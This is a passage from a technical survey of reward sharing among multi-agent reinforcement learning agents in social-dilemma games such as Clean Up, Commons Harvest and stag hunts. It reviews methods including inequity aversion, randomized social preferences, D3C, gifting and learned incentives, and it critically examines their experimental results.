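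*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), a later paper on Honor of Kings, points out that human players want to win but also have individual goals, such as a high personal score, more resources, or more memorable moments. The agents try to improve their human partner's experience by offering support and protection and by sharing resources. This help is meant to go only from agent to person, whereas τ applies equally to every member of a team.

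*Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017) describes an earlier system for StarCraft combat that shared rewards only among interacting units. Each unit's reward was the average result for up to K friendly units it was currently interacting with, minus the average for up to K enemies. The paper's reason is that cooperation within a team is usually local, which a single reward for the whole team does not reflect.

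This resembles full sharing within a small group whose membership changes during the battle. It avoids the noise that distant teammates add to a team-wide mean. But a unit that helps someone outside its current group, for example by drawing enemies away from another part of the battle, receives no immediate credit for it. OpenAI's blend would have given that unit a small share of the benefit wherever its teammates were.

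## Experiments on reward sharing in social dilemmas

Too many things change at once in large game systems to show the effect of reward sharing alone. Researchers can test it more cleanly by choosing smaller games in which selfish agents fail and changing only the reward.

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Most of these experiments use two games on small two-dimensional maps. In both, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and usually sees only the area around it.

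In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which an apple regrows in an empty spot with probability 0.005 per step if there is one apple nearby, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.05 if there are three or more. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and regrowth takes 200 steps on average with one apple nearby and 20 with three or more. A spot with no apples nearby stays empty, so when an agent picks the last apple in a patch, it gets that apple but the whole group loses the ones that would have grown there later.

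Clean Up is the Cleanup game from the earlier experiments with smaller teams. To cooperate, agents have to do unrewarded work rather than hold back. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the water. The orchard is away from the river, so an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. In many versions of both games, agents can also fine each other with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

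Selfish learners do badly in both games, though not always in the same way. When Willis and colleagues trained two to four selfish agents in Commons Harvest, the agents kept the patches alive in all five runs. Groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. As the group grows, each agent bears less of the damage, so overharvesting becomes more tempting. In Clean Up, their selfish agents had already learned to clean. Three of the seven cleaned at the start of the episode, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and came back to clean only when apples had stopped growing.

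People can fail at Clean Up too, so the difficulty isn't just a weakness of learning algorithms. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, found that groups of five people succeeded when they could identify each other, mostly by taking turns, but failed when they were anonymous.

### Measured self-interest levels

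Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level s* of these games by training agents:

1. They started with one agent and added others until there were seven, all learning from individual reward.
2. They then introduced sharing and lowered s in nine steps, continuing to train the same agents. At the first step, an agent's own apple counted 20 times as much as a teammate's, and at the last they counted equally.
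3. They took s* to be the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best total they measured.

Each stage lasted 18 million steps, and the whole procedure was repeated with five random seeds. Every agent had its own network, which let the agents take different roles. Training started from selfish behavior because, if agents abandon a selfish arrangement at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value, rather than one of several.

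The table shows the mean total reward around the thresholds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Own weight : weight on each teammate | s | τ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 5 : 2 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 2 : 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 5 : 3 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

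Willis and colleagues put s* between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. In the simple model of helping from earlier, these ranges would mean that for each apple an agent gives up by cooperating, its teammates gain between 2.5 and 3 apples in Commons Harvest and between 2 and 2.5 in Clean Up.

The jump in Commons Harvest is large, and by s = 0.29 all five runs had recovered. The Clean Up threshold is less certain. The test gave p = 0.06 for s = 0.29, which counts as significantly worse only because the cutoff was 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the Clean Up estimate would rise to the same range as the Commons Harvest estimate, so the results don't establish which game needs more sharing.

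Sharing changed how the agents divided the work. In a recording from Clean Up, one of the three part-time cleaners had switched to cleaning full-time, picking no apples and getting all its reward from what the others picked. But in Commons Harvest, even the group's best total was lower than what a single agent earned alone. At full sharing, all seven agents would have earned more if one had harvested while the other six stood in an empty corner.

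Because s fell in steps, agents at lower values of s had also trained for longer. Willis and colleagues therefore trained new agents directly at fixed values, starting from agents that had learned the game alone. These agents reached a cooperative outcome at s* and at full sharing, but not without sharing, and they performed best at s* in both games. Agents with s slightly above the estimated range also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. Cooperation can thus emerge above s* if agents don't have to unlearn selfish behavior first.

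### A game that only looked like a dilemma

Their third game, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all five, and a blue one gives 3 split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow.

The mushroom game doesn't meet Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, which requires the group's total reward to rise with every additional cooperator. When they mixed agents that ate more green mushrooms with agents that ate fewer, the total was highest with one of the less cooperative agents in the group. Sharing reward also slightly lowered the total for agents trained in the full group from the start, even though these agents ate almost only red mushrooms, which looks selfish.

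Eating green mushrooms was better even for a selfish agent. It immediately receives only 0.4, but more green mushrooms then grow, and it gets a share when others eat them. Agents trained in the full group did not learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later. Agents that started alone received the full 2 for a green mushroom, learned to eat them, and kept doing so as the group grew. Raising τ was therefore the wrong remedy, because agents in the full group already had an incentive to eat green mushrooms but had failed to learn to do so.

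### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

In a stag hunt, selfish agents can already sustain cooperation, but they may be too afraid to start. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent the reward

(1 − α)ρ_i + αρ_j

where ρ_j is its partner's reward. For two players, this is the usual blend with s = 1 − α, so α = 0.5 is full sharing.

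In the basic game, each hunter gets 2 if both hunt, and an agent that forages always gets 1. If a lone hunter gets −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability above 75%. At α = 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because the agent also counts the harm of leaving its partner to hunt alone. Agents that start out moderately doubtful that their partners will hunt can therefore still end up hunting together.

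Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting beliefs leading to joint hunting grows as either player becomes more prosocial. In their experiments, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, because a selfish agent also does better by hunting once it can rely on its partner to hunt. So an agent can earn more for itself in the long run by learning from a reward that includes its partner's. Prosocial agents also reached good outcomes more often than selfish ones in several grid games and an Atari game.

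The results were mixed in larger groups. With five agents, making the central one prosocial helped a lot when the others interacted only with it. When all five interacted with each other, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. The same was true in a game where each agent receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. If all efforts are low, an agent that works harder alone reduces its own reward without raising the minimum. Its blended reward falls whatever α is, so this is another bad equilibrium that sharing does not remove.

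### Penalties for inequality

A blend gives an agent no reason to care how evenly the group divides its reward. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from behavioral economics that does. An agent's reward becomes

ρ_i − [α/(N − 1)]·Σ max(ρ_j − ρ_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)]·Σ max(ρ_i − ρ_j, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents. α penalizes an agent for being behind, which the paper likens to envy, and β penalizes it for being ahead, which the paper likens to guilt. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less.

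The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a running total of 3 and the rest have 1, these parameters give the leader a guilt penalty of 0.1 and each of the others an envy penalty of 2.5.

In Clean Up, a group of five guilty agents earned much more than a group of selfish agents, and two of the five consistently cleaned. An agent that had eaten many apples could reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, since this let the others eat. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent that refuses to clean doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

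In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little and envy helped much more. An envious agent used the beam on agents that were ahead of it, which were often the ones overharvesting, and one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. But the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. A blend would discourage this enforcement in the short term, since a fine immediately takes 51 reward from the group and any benefit comes later.

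Inequality penalties seem to work partly because they arrive almost immediately, while the damage from overharvesting appears much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. The guilt penalty worked only when a large part of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the agents that did. The envy penalty did not have this weakness.

### Social value orientation and mixed populations

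McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others. They express the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others ÷ own reward)

The agent's reward is ρ_i − w·|target − θ|, where w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° favors outcomes where the agent gets all the reward, 45° favors outcomes where it gets as much as the others get on average, and 90° favors outcomes where the others get all of it.

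This target is not equivalent to τ. In the apple field from the first section, if agent 1 gathers, it gets 4 apples and agent 2 gets 2, an angle of 27°. If agent 1 holds the gate, it gets 1 apple and agent 2 gets 8, an angle of 83°. With a target of 45°, agent 1 is closer to the target when it gathers, although holding the gate gives the group three more apples. The angle also stays the same if everyone's reward is halved.

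McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean. Equality is 1 when all agents receive the same reward and close to 0 when one agent receives nearly all of it.

| Targets | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
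|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists had the highest total reward in HarvestPatch but divided it very unevenly. Every agent was trained to favor the others' reward, but some still had to collect the apples, so a few specialized in collecting while the rest worked for them or held back. In Clean Up, mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned over three times as much as the altruists and shared it more equally.

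McKee and colleagues credit diversity for such results, but they trained no uniform population with a target of 75°, so the gain in Clean Up could come from the less extreme target instead. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared at the same mean only at 45°, where diversity made little difference. The mixed populations earned somewhat more in HarvestPatch, with a wide spread between runs, and neither kind of population learned to keep the river clean in Clean Up. There were only four uniform populations for each target.

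### Combining generosity and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others' reward with concern for equality in one formula. For two agents, with s as the weight on an agent's own reward, it is

[s·ρ_1^q + (1 − s)·ρ_2^q]^(1/q)

At q = 1 the formula is an ordinary blend, and lower values of q favor equal outcomes. With the Clean Up settings, s = 0.3 and q = 0.2, an outcome of four apples each is worth 4 to an agent, while eight for its partner and none for itself is worth only 1.3. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to each agent's total future reward rather than to the reward at each step, so agents can take turns without a penalty.

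One experiment tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. With the combined preference, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. With full sharing, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. The combined preference earned about 310 points per episode, compared with 180 for full sharing, 140 for inequity aversion and 120 for selfish agents. In separate tests, putting more weight on the partner increased the amount of cleaning, while lowering q mainly made the division of work more even. The combined preference also did best in Harvest, but the main comparison there used a single seed.

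Xu and colleagues tested their logarithmic fairness measure in Clean Up with seven agents. When all agents maximized the sum of the logarithms, together they ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 when they maximized the plain sum. Under the plain sum, only two of the seven learned to harvest.

Agents trained on the plain sum should have collected at least as many apples, since that is exactly what the sum rewards, so they must have failed to learn the best behavior. The logarithm may help because it divides each teammate's part of the learning signal by how much that teammate already earns, so a successful harvester no longer dominates everyone's reward. However, Xu and colleagues trained for only 300,000 steps, with episodes of 100 steps, so agents with the plain sum may have needed more time.

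### Judging rewards that agents cannot see

All of these methods require agents to know one another's rewards. That is easy in a simulation but not for, say, cars from different manufacturers. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. During training, it can also see its teammates' observations and actions, so it applies the same predictor to them and uses the predicted rewards in an ordinary social preference. If an agent has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it assumes the same is true for a teammate.

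Settings were chosen using three seeds, and each method was then trained on eight new ones. In Clean Up with five agents, agents that received their teammates' true rewards as a bonus had the highest total, 1,530. Among them, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that relied on predictions earned about 12% less in total, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

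These agents also did better than inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards, even though they had less information. This is probably because they also estimated each teammate's expected future rewards. Without such an estimate, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Agents given true rewards and a strong guilt penalty stopped eating altogether. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding rewards is an advantage in itself.

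When agents could see only part of the map, the estimate of future reward showed differences between agents that didn't exist, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Adding the predictions to the policy update instead of to the reward was more robust. In Commons Harvest, the best agents using predictions earned twice as much as selfish agents. Agents with true rewards earned even more, but nearly all of their extra apples went to one agent.

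Mohamed and colleagues also tried a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents valued each apple at 2. This made the other agents' predictions wrong, but the agents still cooperated and divided reward more evenly than agents with true rewards did. No method directed more apples to the agents that valued them most.

### Partial sharing compared with full sharing

Several of these papers suggest that agents do best when they keep some self-interest. The clearest test comes from the three-weight experiments by Radke and colleagues mentioned earlier, which tried 21 combinations of weights on six agents in Clean Up, with eight seeds each. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group's mean (τ = 0.8), agents earned an average reward of 305.5, which is 33% more than the 230.3 they earned under full sharing.

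As in Radke and colleagues' experiment with smaller teams, full sharing typically left four agents cleaning and two picking. At τ = 0.8, two cleaned and four picked. They report about 600 apples for each of the four pickers, which would average 400 across all six agents. The reported average is 305.5, so some of the eight runs probably did not reach this division. The 33% figure also comes from one of the best of 21 settings, so part of it may be luck.

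Other results point the same way but add less than they seem to:

- In the validation runs by Willis and colleagues, s* did better than full sharing in both games, with five seeds. In the stepwise runs, however, values of s just below s* were not significantly worse. At very low s in Clean Up, one of the five seeds became unstable, which can noticeably lower an average over so few runs.
- Xu and colleagues got the most apples with a weight of 0.7 on each teammate's logarithm, and the fewest with equal weights. For seven agents, a weight of 0.7 corresponds to τ = 0.94, so the best setting was still close to full sharing. A different training algorithm did best at 0.5, but its results were very noisy.
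- The combined preference of Wei and colleagues beat full sharing with ten seeds, but it is not a case of partial sharing. Its agents put 0.7 of the weight on their partner, whereas full sharing between two agents would put 0.5 there.

In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Durugkar, Liebman and Stone study a related mixture in which agents share a task but have their own preferences about how to do it. They prove that agents can reach an equilibrium with the best possible task reward even if their preferences don't fully match the task. Radke and colleagues report that the groups in this study performed best when agents had some selfish preferences. But having a preference about how to do a task is different from keeping more of the reward, so this finding supports partial reward sharing only by analogy.

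Full sharing did best in the prisoner's dilemma that Radke and colleagues also tested. In that game, 25 agents met in random pairs, and a cooperator gave its partner up to five times the reward it gave up. With 25 agents and τ = 0.8, helping one partner is worthwhile only if the partner gains more than 7.25 times what the helper gives up. In Clean Up, one agent's cleaning can help all the others, so the same τ gives an agent much more reason to help. The prisoner's dilemma is also easier to learn, because agents only choose between two actions and don't have to divide up roles.

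Here too, incentives cannot explain why full sharing does worse in Clean Up, because a better division of work would have earned every agent more. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) make the general point in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that rewarding agents for others' well-being creates a credit assignment problem. In the earlier noise model, an agent in a team of six needs 3.3 times as many samples to improve its own work at τ = 1 as at τ = 0.8. A cleaner that tries picking also gets twice as much reward for its own apple at τ = 0.8 as at τ = 1, so it can more easily discover that the group has too many cleaners.

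If this explanation is right, the advantage of partial sharing should shrink when agents have a better learning signal. Researchers could test this by training agents in Clean Up on difference rewards, which keep the group's goal but remove much of the noise. They could also train agents at τ = 0.8 until two clean and four pick, then raise τ to 1. If the agents kept that division, it would suggest that full sharing only makes good behavior harder to find, whereas a drift back to four cleaners would suggest that it also makes such behavior harder to keep.

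## Mixtures that are learned, traded or randomized

An agent that trains with a fixed blend usually learns alongside partners that have the same blend. Baker warns that if agents only meet cooperators in training, there is no guarantee of how they will treat a defector. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent with τ above 2/3 gets more blended reward by cooperating, even with a defector. If it had learned to maximize that reward, it would keep cooperating with a partner that always defects. Over ten rounds, it would lose 20 points and the defector would gain 40.

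Selfish agents avoid this, but they usually defect against each other. A designer might want an agent that cooperates with cooperators and stops when others defect. No fixed τ makes an agent prefer to act this way in a single round of the game, because greed and fear disappear at the same value of τ. Over repeated rounds, an agent can learn to respond to what its partner did, if training gives it a reason to.

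### Random sharing that agents cannot fully see

Baker's method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), changes the sharing in every episode and hides part of it from the agents. A training episode has four steps:

1. The program divides the agents into groups at random. Some groups contain only one agent.
2. Within each group, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for the weight each agent puts on itself and on every other member. It then scales each agent's weights so that they add up to 1. Weights between groups are zero.
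3. Each agent sees every weight with random noise added. The program draws the noise level separately for each agent and each weight, up to a maximum called σ_max, and tells the agent what the level is.
4. The agents play the episode and learn from the shared rewards.

For testing, Baker removes the noise and all reward sharing, so the agents play the original selfish game. OpenAI Five's designers also tried randomizing τ, but they gave the network the value of τ, so the heroes did not have to infer it.

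With two agents, half of the episodes put them in separate groups. When they share a group, an agent's weight on itself is below 2/3 three times out of four. An agent would therefore do better by cooperating, even in a single round, in three episodes out of eight, and by defecting in the rest. An agent that cannot see its partner's weights clearly can learn about them from the partner's moves.

Baker trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every round had a 10% chance of being the last. Selfish agents learned to defect every time. RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other, even though they shared no reward in the test, and they learned faster when σ_max was higher. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity was less stable when the agents trained without noise.

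Baker then varied how equally the members of a group shared reward. When they shared equally and there was no noise, reciprocity never emerged. In that setup a partner is either a full teammate, with whom cooperating is always the better choice, or a stranger with no stake in the agent's reward. Both agents know which, so they have little to learn from watching each other. The test for reciprocity was easy to pass, since an agent only had to defect once more in ten rounds against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Failing it is therefore informative, but passing it is only weak evidence that an agent protects itself well.

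The noise also had to differ between agents. When all agents saw the same noisy weights, they ended up defecting every round. When they had the same noise levels but saw different values, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with the constant defector. Replacing an agent with a random earlier version of itself 10% of the time during training also made reciprocity much more stable, so the result was not due to random sharing alone.

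In Cleanup and Harvest, RUSP agents earned far more than selfish ones, and the noise made no important difference. Baker reports only the group's total reward for these games, so the results don't show whether the agents would stop cleaning for someone who never cleaned.

### Reputation and coalitions

To test whether agents could judge others by reputation, Baker trained them in groups of three. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched until the last round and then faced a program it had never played. RUSP agents defected more often if the program had defected against others. Neither selfish agents nor agents trained without noise learned to do this.

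In a harder test, an agent played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play an agent that always defected. Ideally, the first agent would then cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. In some runs it cooperated with the old partner up to 60% more often than with the defector, but only if training had included both noise and frequent play against past versions.

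Baker also tested whether agents would form teams. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents picks another agent or sits out. Two agents that pick each other get 2 each. If a pick is not returned, the picker loses 2 and the agent it picked gains 1. A paired agent can therefore get 3 in a round by pairing with a new partner while its old one still picks it, and the old partner loses 2. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode, and the random grouping in step 1 made the pairs more stable.

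In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents compete for food that can sustain only two. Each agent gets 1 for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies, then returns to the game. Deaths among selfish agents were spread fairly evenly. RUSP agents died less often and earned a higher total reward, but with σ_max = 1 up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Two agents had apparently learned to keep the third away from the food, although the test gave the agents no shared reward and no assigned teams.

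### Agents that adjust their own shares

RUSP draws the weights at random, but agents can also learn them. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent decide how to divide its own reward among the group. An agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward and can only hand out what it earns, so sharing never changes the group's total reward.

The aim is to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in a game's worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Computing it exactly would require finding every equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues instead derive an upper bound for the small region of behavior that the agents pass through as they learn. Each agent can lower its part of the bound by trial and error:

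1. It changes its shares slightly in a random direction.
2. It keeps the new shares for a random number of training steps while everyone continues to learn.
3. If its average return has fallen, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player repeats a move that worked and changes one that did not.

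One test of D3C has four drivers who each want a short commute. On the original roads, they spread out and take 65 minutes each. When a shortcut opens, each driver can save time by using it, but if all four do, each commute lasts 80 minutes. Drivers using D3C ended up with an average time close to the best possible.

In Coins, two agents each get a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its color. D3C agents earned nearly as much in total as fully cooperative agents, but their cooperation could lapse. In one run, both agents began keeping more of their own reward, took each other's coins for a while, and then returned to sharing. Gemp and colleagues saw similar swings under many settings.

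In Cleanup, D3C raised both the group's total reward and the agents' individual rewards compared with no reward sharing. Agents trained directly on the group's total always split into three that ate and two that cleaned. D3C agents took turns eating and cleaning, and all of them earned some reward.

In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) let agents share reward only with their neighbors and change the shares at every step. Each agent has one policy that chooses what fraction of its reward to give each neighbor and another that chooses its actions in the game. The action policy learns from the agent's reward after sharing, while the sharing policy learns to raise the total reward of all agents. Training alternates between the two policies.

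In a small test, two agents could race for a nearby goal or walk to separate goals farther away. Selfish agents both raced, so only one scored. With learned sharing, one agent began by giving all its reward to the other. That agent then had nothing to gain from winning the race, and its partner gained more if both reached a goal.

Yi and colleagues also ran tests in a game called Jungle, in which 20 agents look for food and can attack each other, and on two simulated road networks with an agent at every intersection. Higher scores are better in Jungle, while lower scores are better on the road networks.

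| Task | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle: average reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 36 intersections: red lights per vehicle at each | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Part of Shenzhen: red lights per vehicle at each | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 |

On the 36-intersection network, most agents kept less of their reward during the two rush periods, and least during the busier one. This suggests the best amount of sharing changes with the situation, and a constant τ cannot adjust to that. But the table gives only one set of fixed shares for each task, so a better constant might have closed some of the gap.

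The sharing policies optimize the total reward of all agents, so the method suits agents that belong to one designer. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) varies the fraction of reward an agent gives away by recipient. The fraction equals a computed measure of the relationship between the two agents.

### Gifts

Lupu and Precup introduced gifting, which gives each agent an extra action that sends reward to another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses whatever it sends. In the other, the giver draws on a fixed budget that refills every episode.

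*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that at a pure equilibrium of a single-round game, agents give no zero-sum gifts. Whatever the others do, an agent gets more reward by making the same move without giving a gift. Gifts can therefore affect only how agents learn on the way to an equilibrium.

They tested this in the stag hunt from the previous section, with gifts worth 10 and three penalties for hunting alone. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with both agents hunting.

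| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting alone carried a heavy penalty, but about four in five runs still failed. With four agents and a penalty of −6, gifts raised the success rate only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

The paper's explanation is that gifts make hunting less risky for the recipient. This doesn't fit a single-round game. Both agents act at the same time, so a gift cannot depend on whether the recipient hunted. On average, the gift adds the same amount to the recipient's reward whether it hunts or forages, so the recipient has no extra reason to hunt.

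At least in the paper's exact calculations of how agents learn, the benefit must come from how gifting changes the giver's own learning. A gift lowers the giver's reward by 10, so an agent quickly learns to stop giving. The update that makes gifts less likely makes the agent's other moves more likely, especially the one it already makes most often. An agent that hunts often at the start can therefore settle on hunting before the losses from hunting alone teach it to stop. In a repeated game, where gifts could reward a partner for having hunted earlier, the success rate rose from 0 to 19.7%.

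### Learned incentives

A useful payment has to depend on what the recipient does. In the apple field, agent 2 could pay agent 1 for holding the gate. Agent 1 gives up three apples by holding it and agent 2 gains six, so any payment between three and six apples leaves both better off.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering such transfers of reward. A transfer changes the recipient's behavior only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes. The giver's algorithm evaluates the transfer within the current episode, so it counts the reward given up but not any later benefit.

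Their method, LIO, gives each agent a separate network that decides how much to pay every other agent, based on what it observes and what the others do. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents play, and each receives its game reward plus any payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy using that combined reward.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each payer works out how its payments changed the others' updates, and how those updates changed its own game reward. It adjusts its payments to raise that reward, minus a cost for paying.

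The agent giving rewards needs information about how the recipients learn, although Yang and colleagues also got the method to work when that agent had to estimate the recipients' policies from their behavior.

In the Escape Room game, one agent can earn a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learners never solved the game. When given an extra action that lets them reward each other, they solved it in some runs but not others. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, with one agent rewarding the other for pulling the lever.

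In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. For much of training, the apple-eating agent gave more for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. Later it started rewarding misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cleaner had stopped missing by then, so the other agent no longer experienced the difference between hits and misses.

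Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself. The two game rewards added up to about −3 a round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. In the usual payoffs for this version, cooperating with a defector lowers a player's reward by 1 compared with defecting, so an incentive just above 1 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. That would leave the recipient barely better off than if both had defected.

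Gemp and colleagues object that methods like LIO create extra reward from an unexplained source. In LIO, the reward an agent gives to others counts against it when it learns how much to give, but is not subtracted from the reward that trains its policy.

### Markets in reward shares

An agent can take a stake in another agent's results instead of rewarding it for an action. Willis and colleagues credit Schmid and colleagues with the idea of a market where agents trade shares of their future rewards.

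Suppose agent 1 acquires 60% of agent 2's harvest and keeps all of its own. It now receives 5.2 apples for gathering and 5.8 for holding the gate, so it holds the gate. Agent 2 keeps 3.2 apples, compared with 2 before the trade. Both agents gain even if agent 2 gives the share away, and agent 1 could trade up to 1.8 apples for it without being worse off than before.

The share is hard to price. Based on past harvests, it is worth 60% of two apples, or 1.2. But if agent 1 foresees that it will hold the gate, the share brings 4.8 apples, while agent 1 loses three of its own. Willis and colleagues consider this need for a fair valuation a drawback of the market and prefer that agents commit to fixed transfers before the game.

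Either arrangement has an advantage over rewarding specific actions, because nobody has to list in advance what the other agent should do in every situation. A stake in agent 2's reward gives agent 1 a reason to help in any way it can, including ways nobody anticipated. It also gives agent 1 a reason to help agent 2 take apples from another agent.

### Rewards evolved by selection

Agents can also inherit their reward weights. DeepMind's Capture the Flag system trained a population of agents, each learning from its own weighted rewards for events such as capturing a flag. The training program periodically replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of agents that won more often. DeepMind used a similar procedure for simulated soccer players, whose weights covered events such as moving toward the ball.

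Nobody has to choose τ in such a system. If rewarding agents for a teammate's success helps a team win, selection can raise the weight on that reward. Selection also compares weights by wins, which avoids the problem OpenAI found when its altered agent won more games without earning more shaped reward. But it can favor any weights that help a team win, including ones that make agents ruthless toward opponents. It is also slow, because agents must train for a period with each set of weights before it can be evaluated. Yang and colleagues contrast evolved rewards with the rewards that LIO agents give each other, which change as quickly as the agents' policies do.

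### Different preferences for different agents

A common τ gives every agent the same mixture, but teammates with different jobs may need different ones. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each agent receives the same team reward plus its own mixture of extra objectives. The mixture weights objectives such as speed and safety rather than teammates' rewards.

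A two-agent example proves that giving each agent its own weights can work better than any weights the agents share. Each agent picks a number, and the team does best when agent 1 picks 1/2 and agent 2 picks −1/2. Each agent divides its weight between two extra objectives, one rewarding numbers close to 1 and the other rewarding numbers close to −1.

| Weights on the two objectives: agent 1, agent 2 | Numbers the agents learn | Team return |
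|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2): the best common weights | 1/4, −1/4 | −1.5625 |
| (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 3/4) | 1/2, −1/2 | −1.5 |
| (1/4, 3/4), (3/4, 1/4) | 0, 0 | −1.75 |

Equal weights pull both agents toward 0, and any other common weights pull them both to the same side. Personal weights can pull them apart and reach the best possible return, which is −1.5 because the agents' choices include some randomness. Swapping the agents' weights gives the worst result in the table, so different weights help only when each agent has the right ones.

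Personal weights solve a problem that the extra objectives cause. Without those objectives, agents following the exact team reward would learn 1/2 and −1/2 with no need for personal weights. Designers add such objectives for the same reason they add other shaped rewards, and personal weights can limit the resulting distortion.

In this method, each agent has a network that chooses its weights based on what the agent observes. The networks learn from the team reward, plus a bonus for choosing weights that differ from each other's. In a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, the method succeeded every time, while a standard algorithm with equal weights succeeded 80% of the time. Its advantage was small in several other tasks, and each comparison used three training runs. In a simulated road intersection, a variant that kept the cars' preferences apart had fewer collisions than an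 ordinary learner (23% against 32%), but about 30% fewer cars got through per hour.

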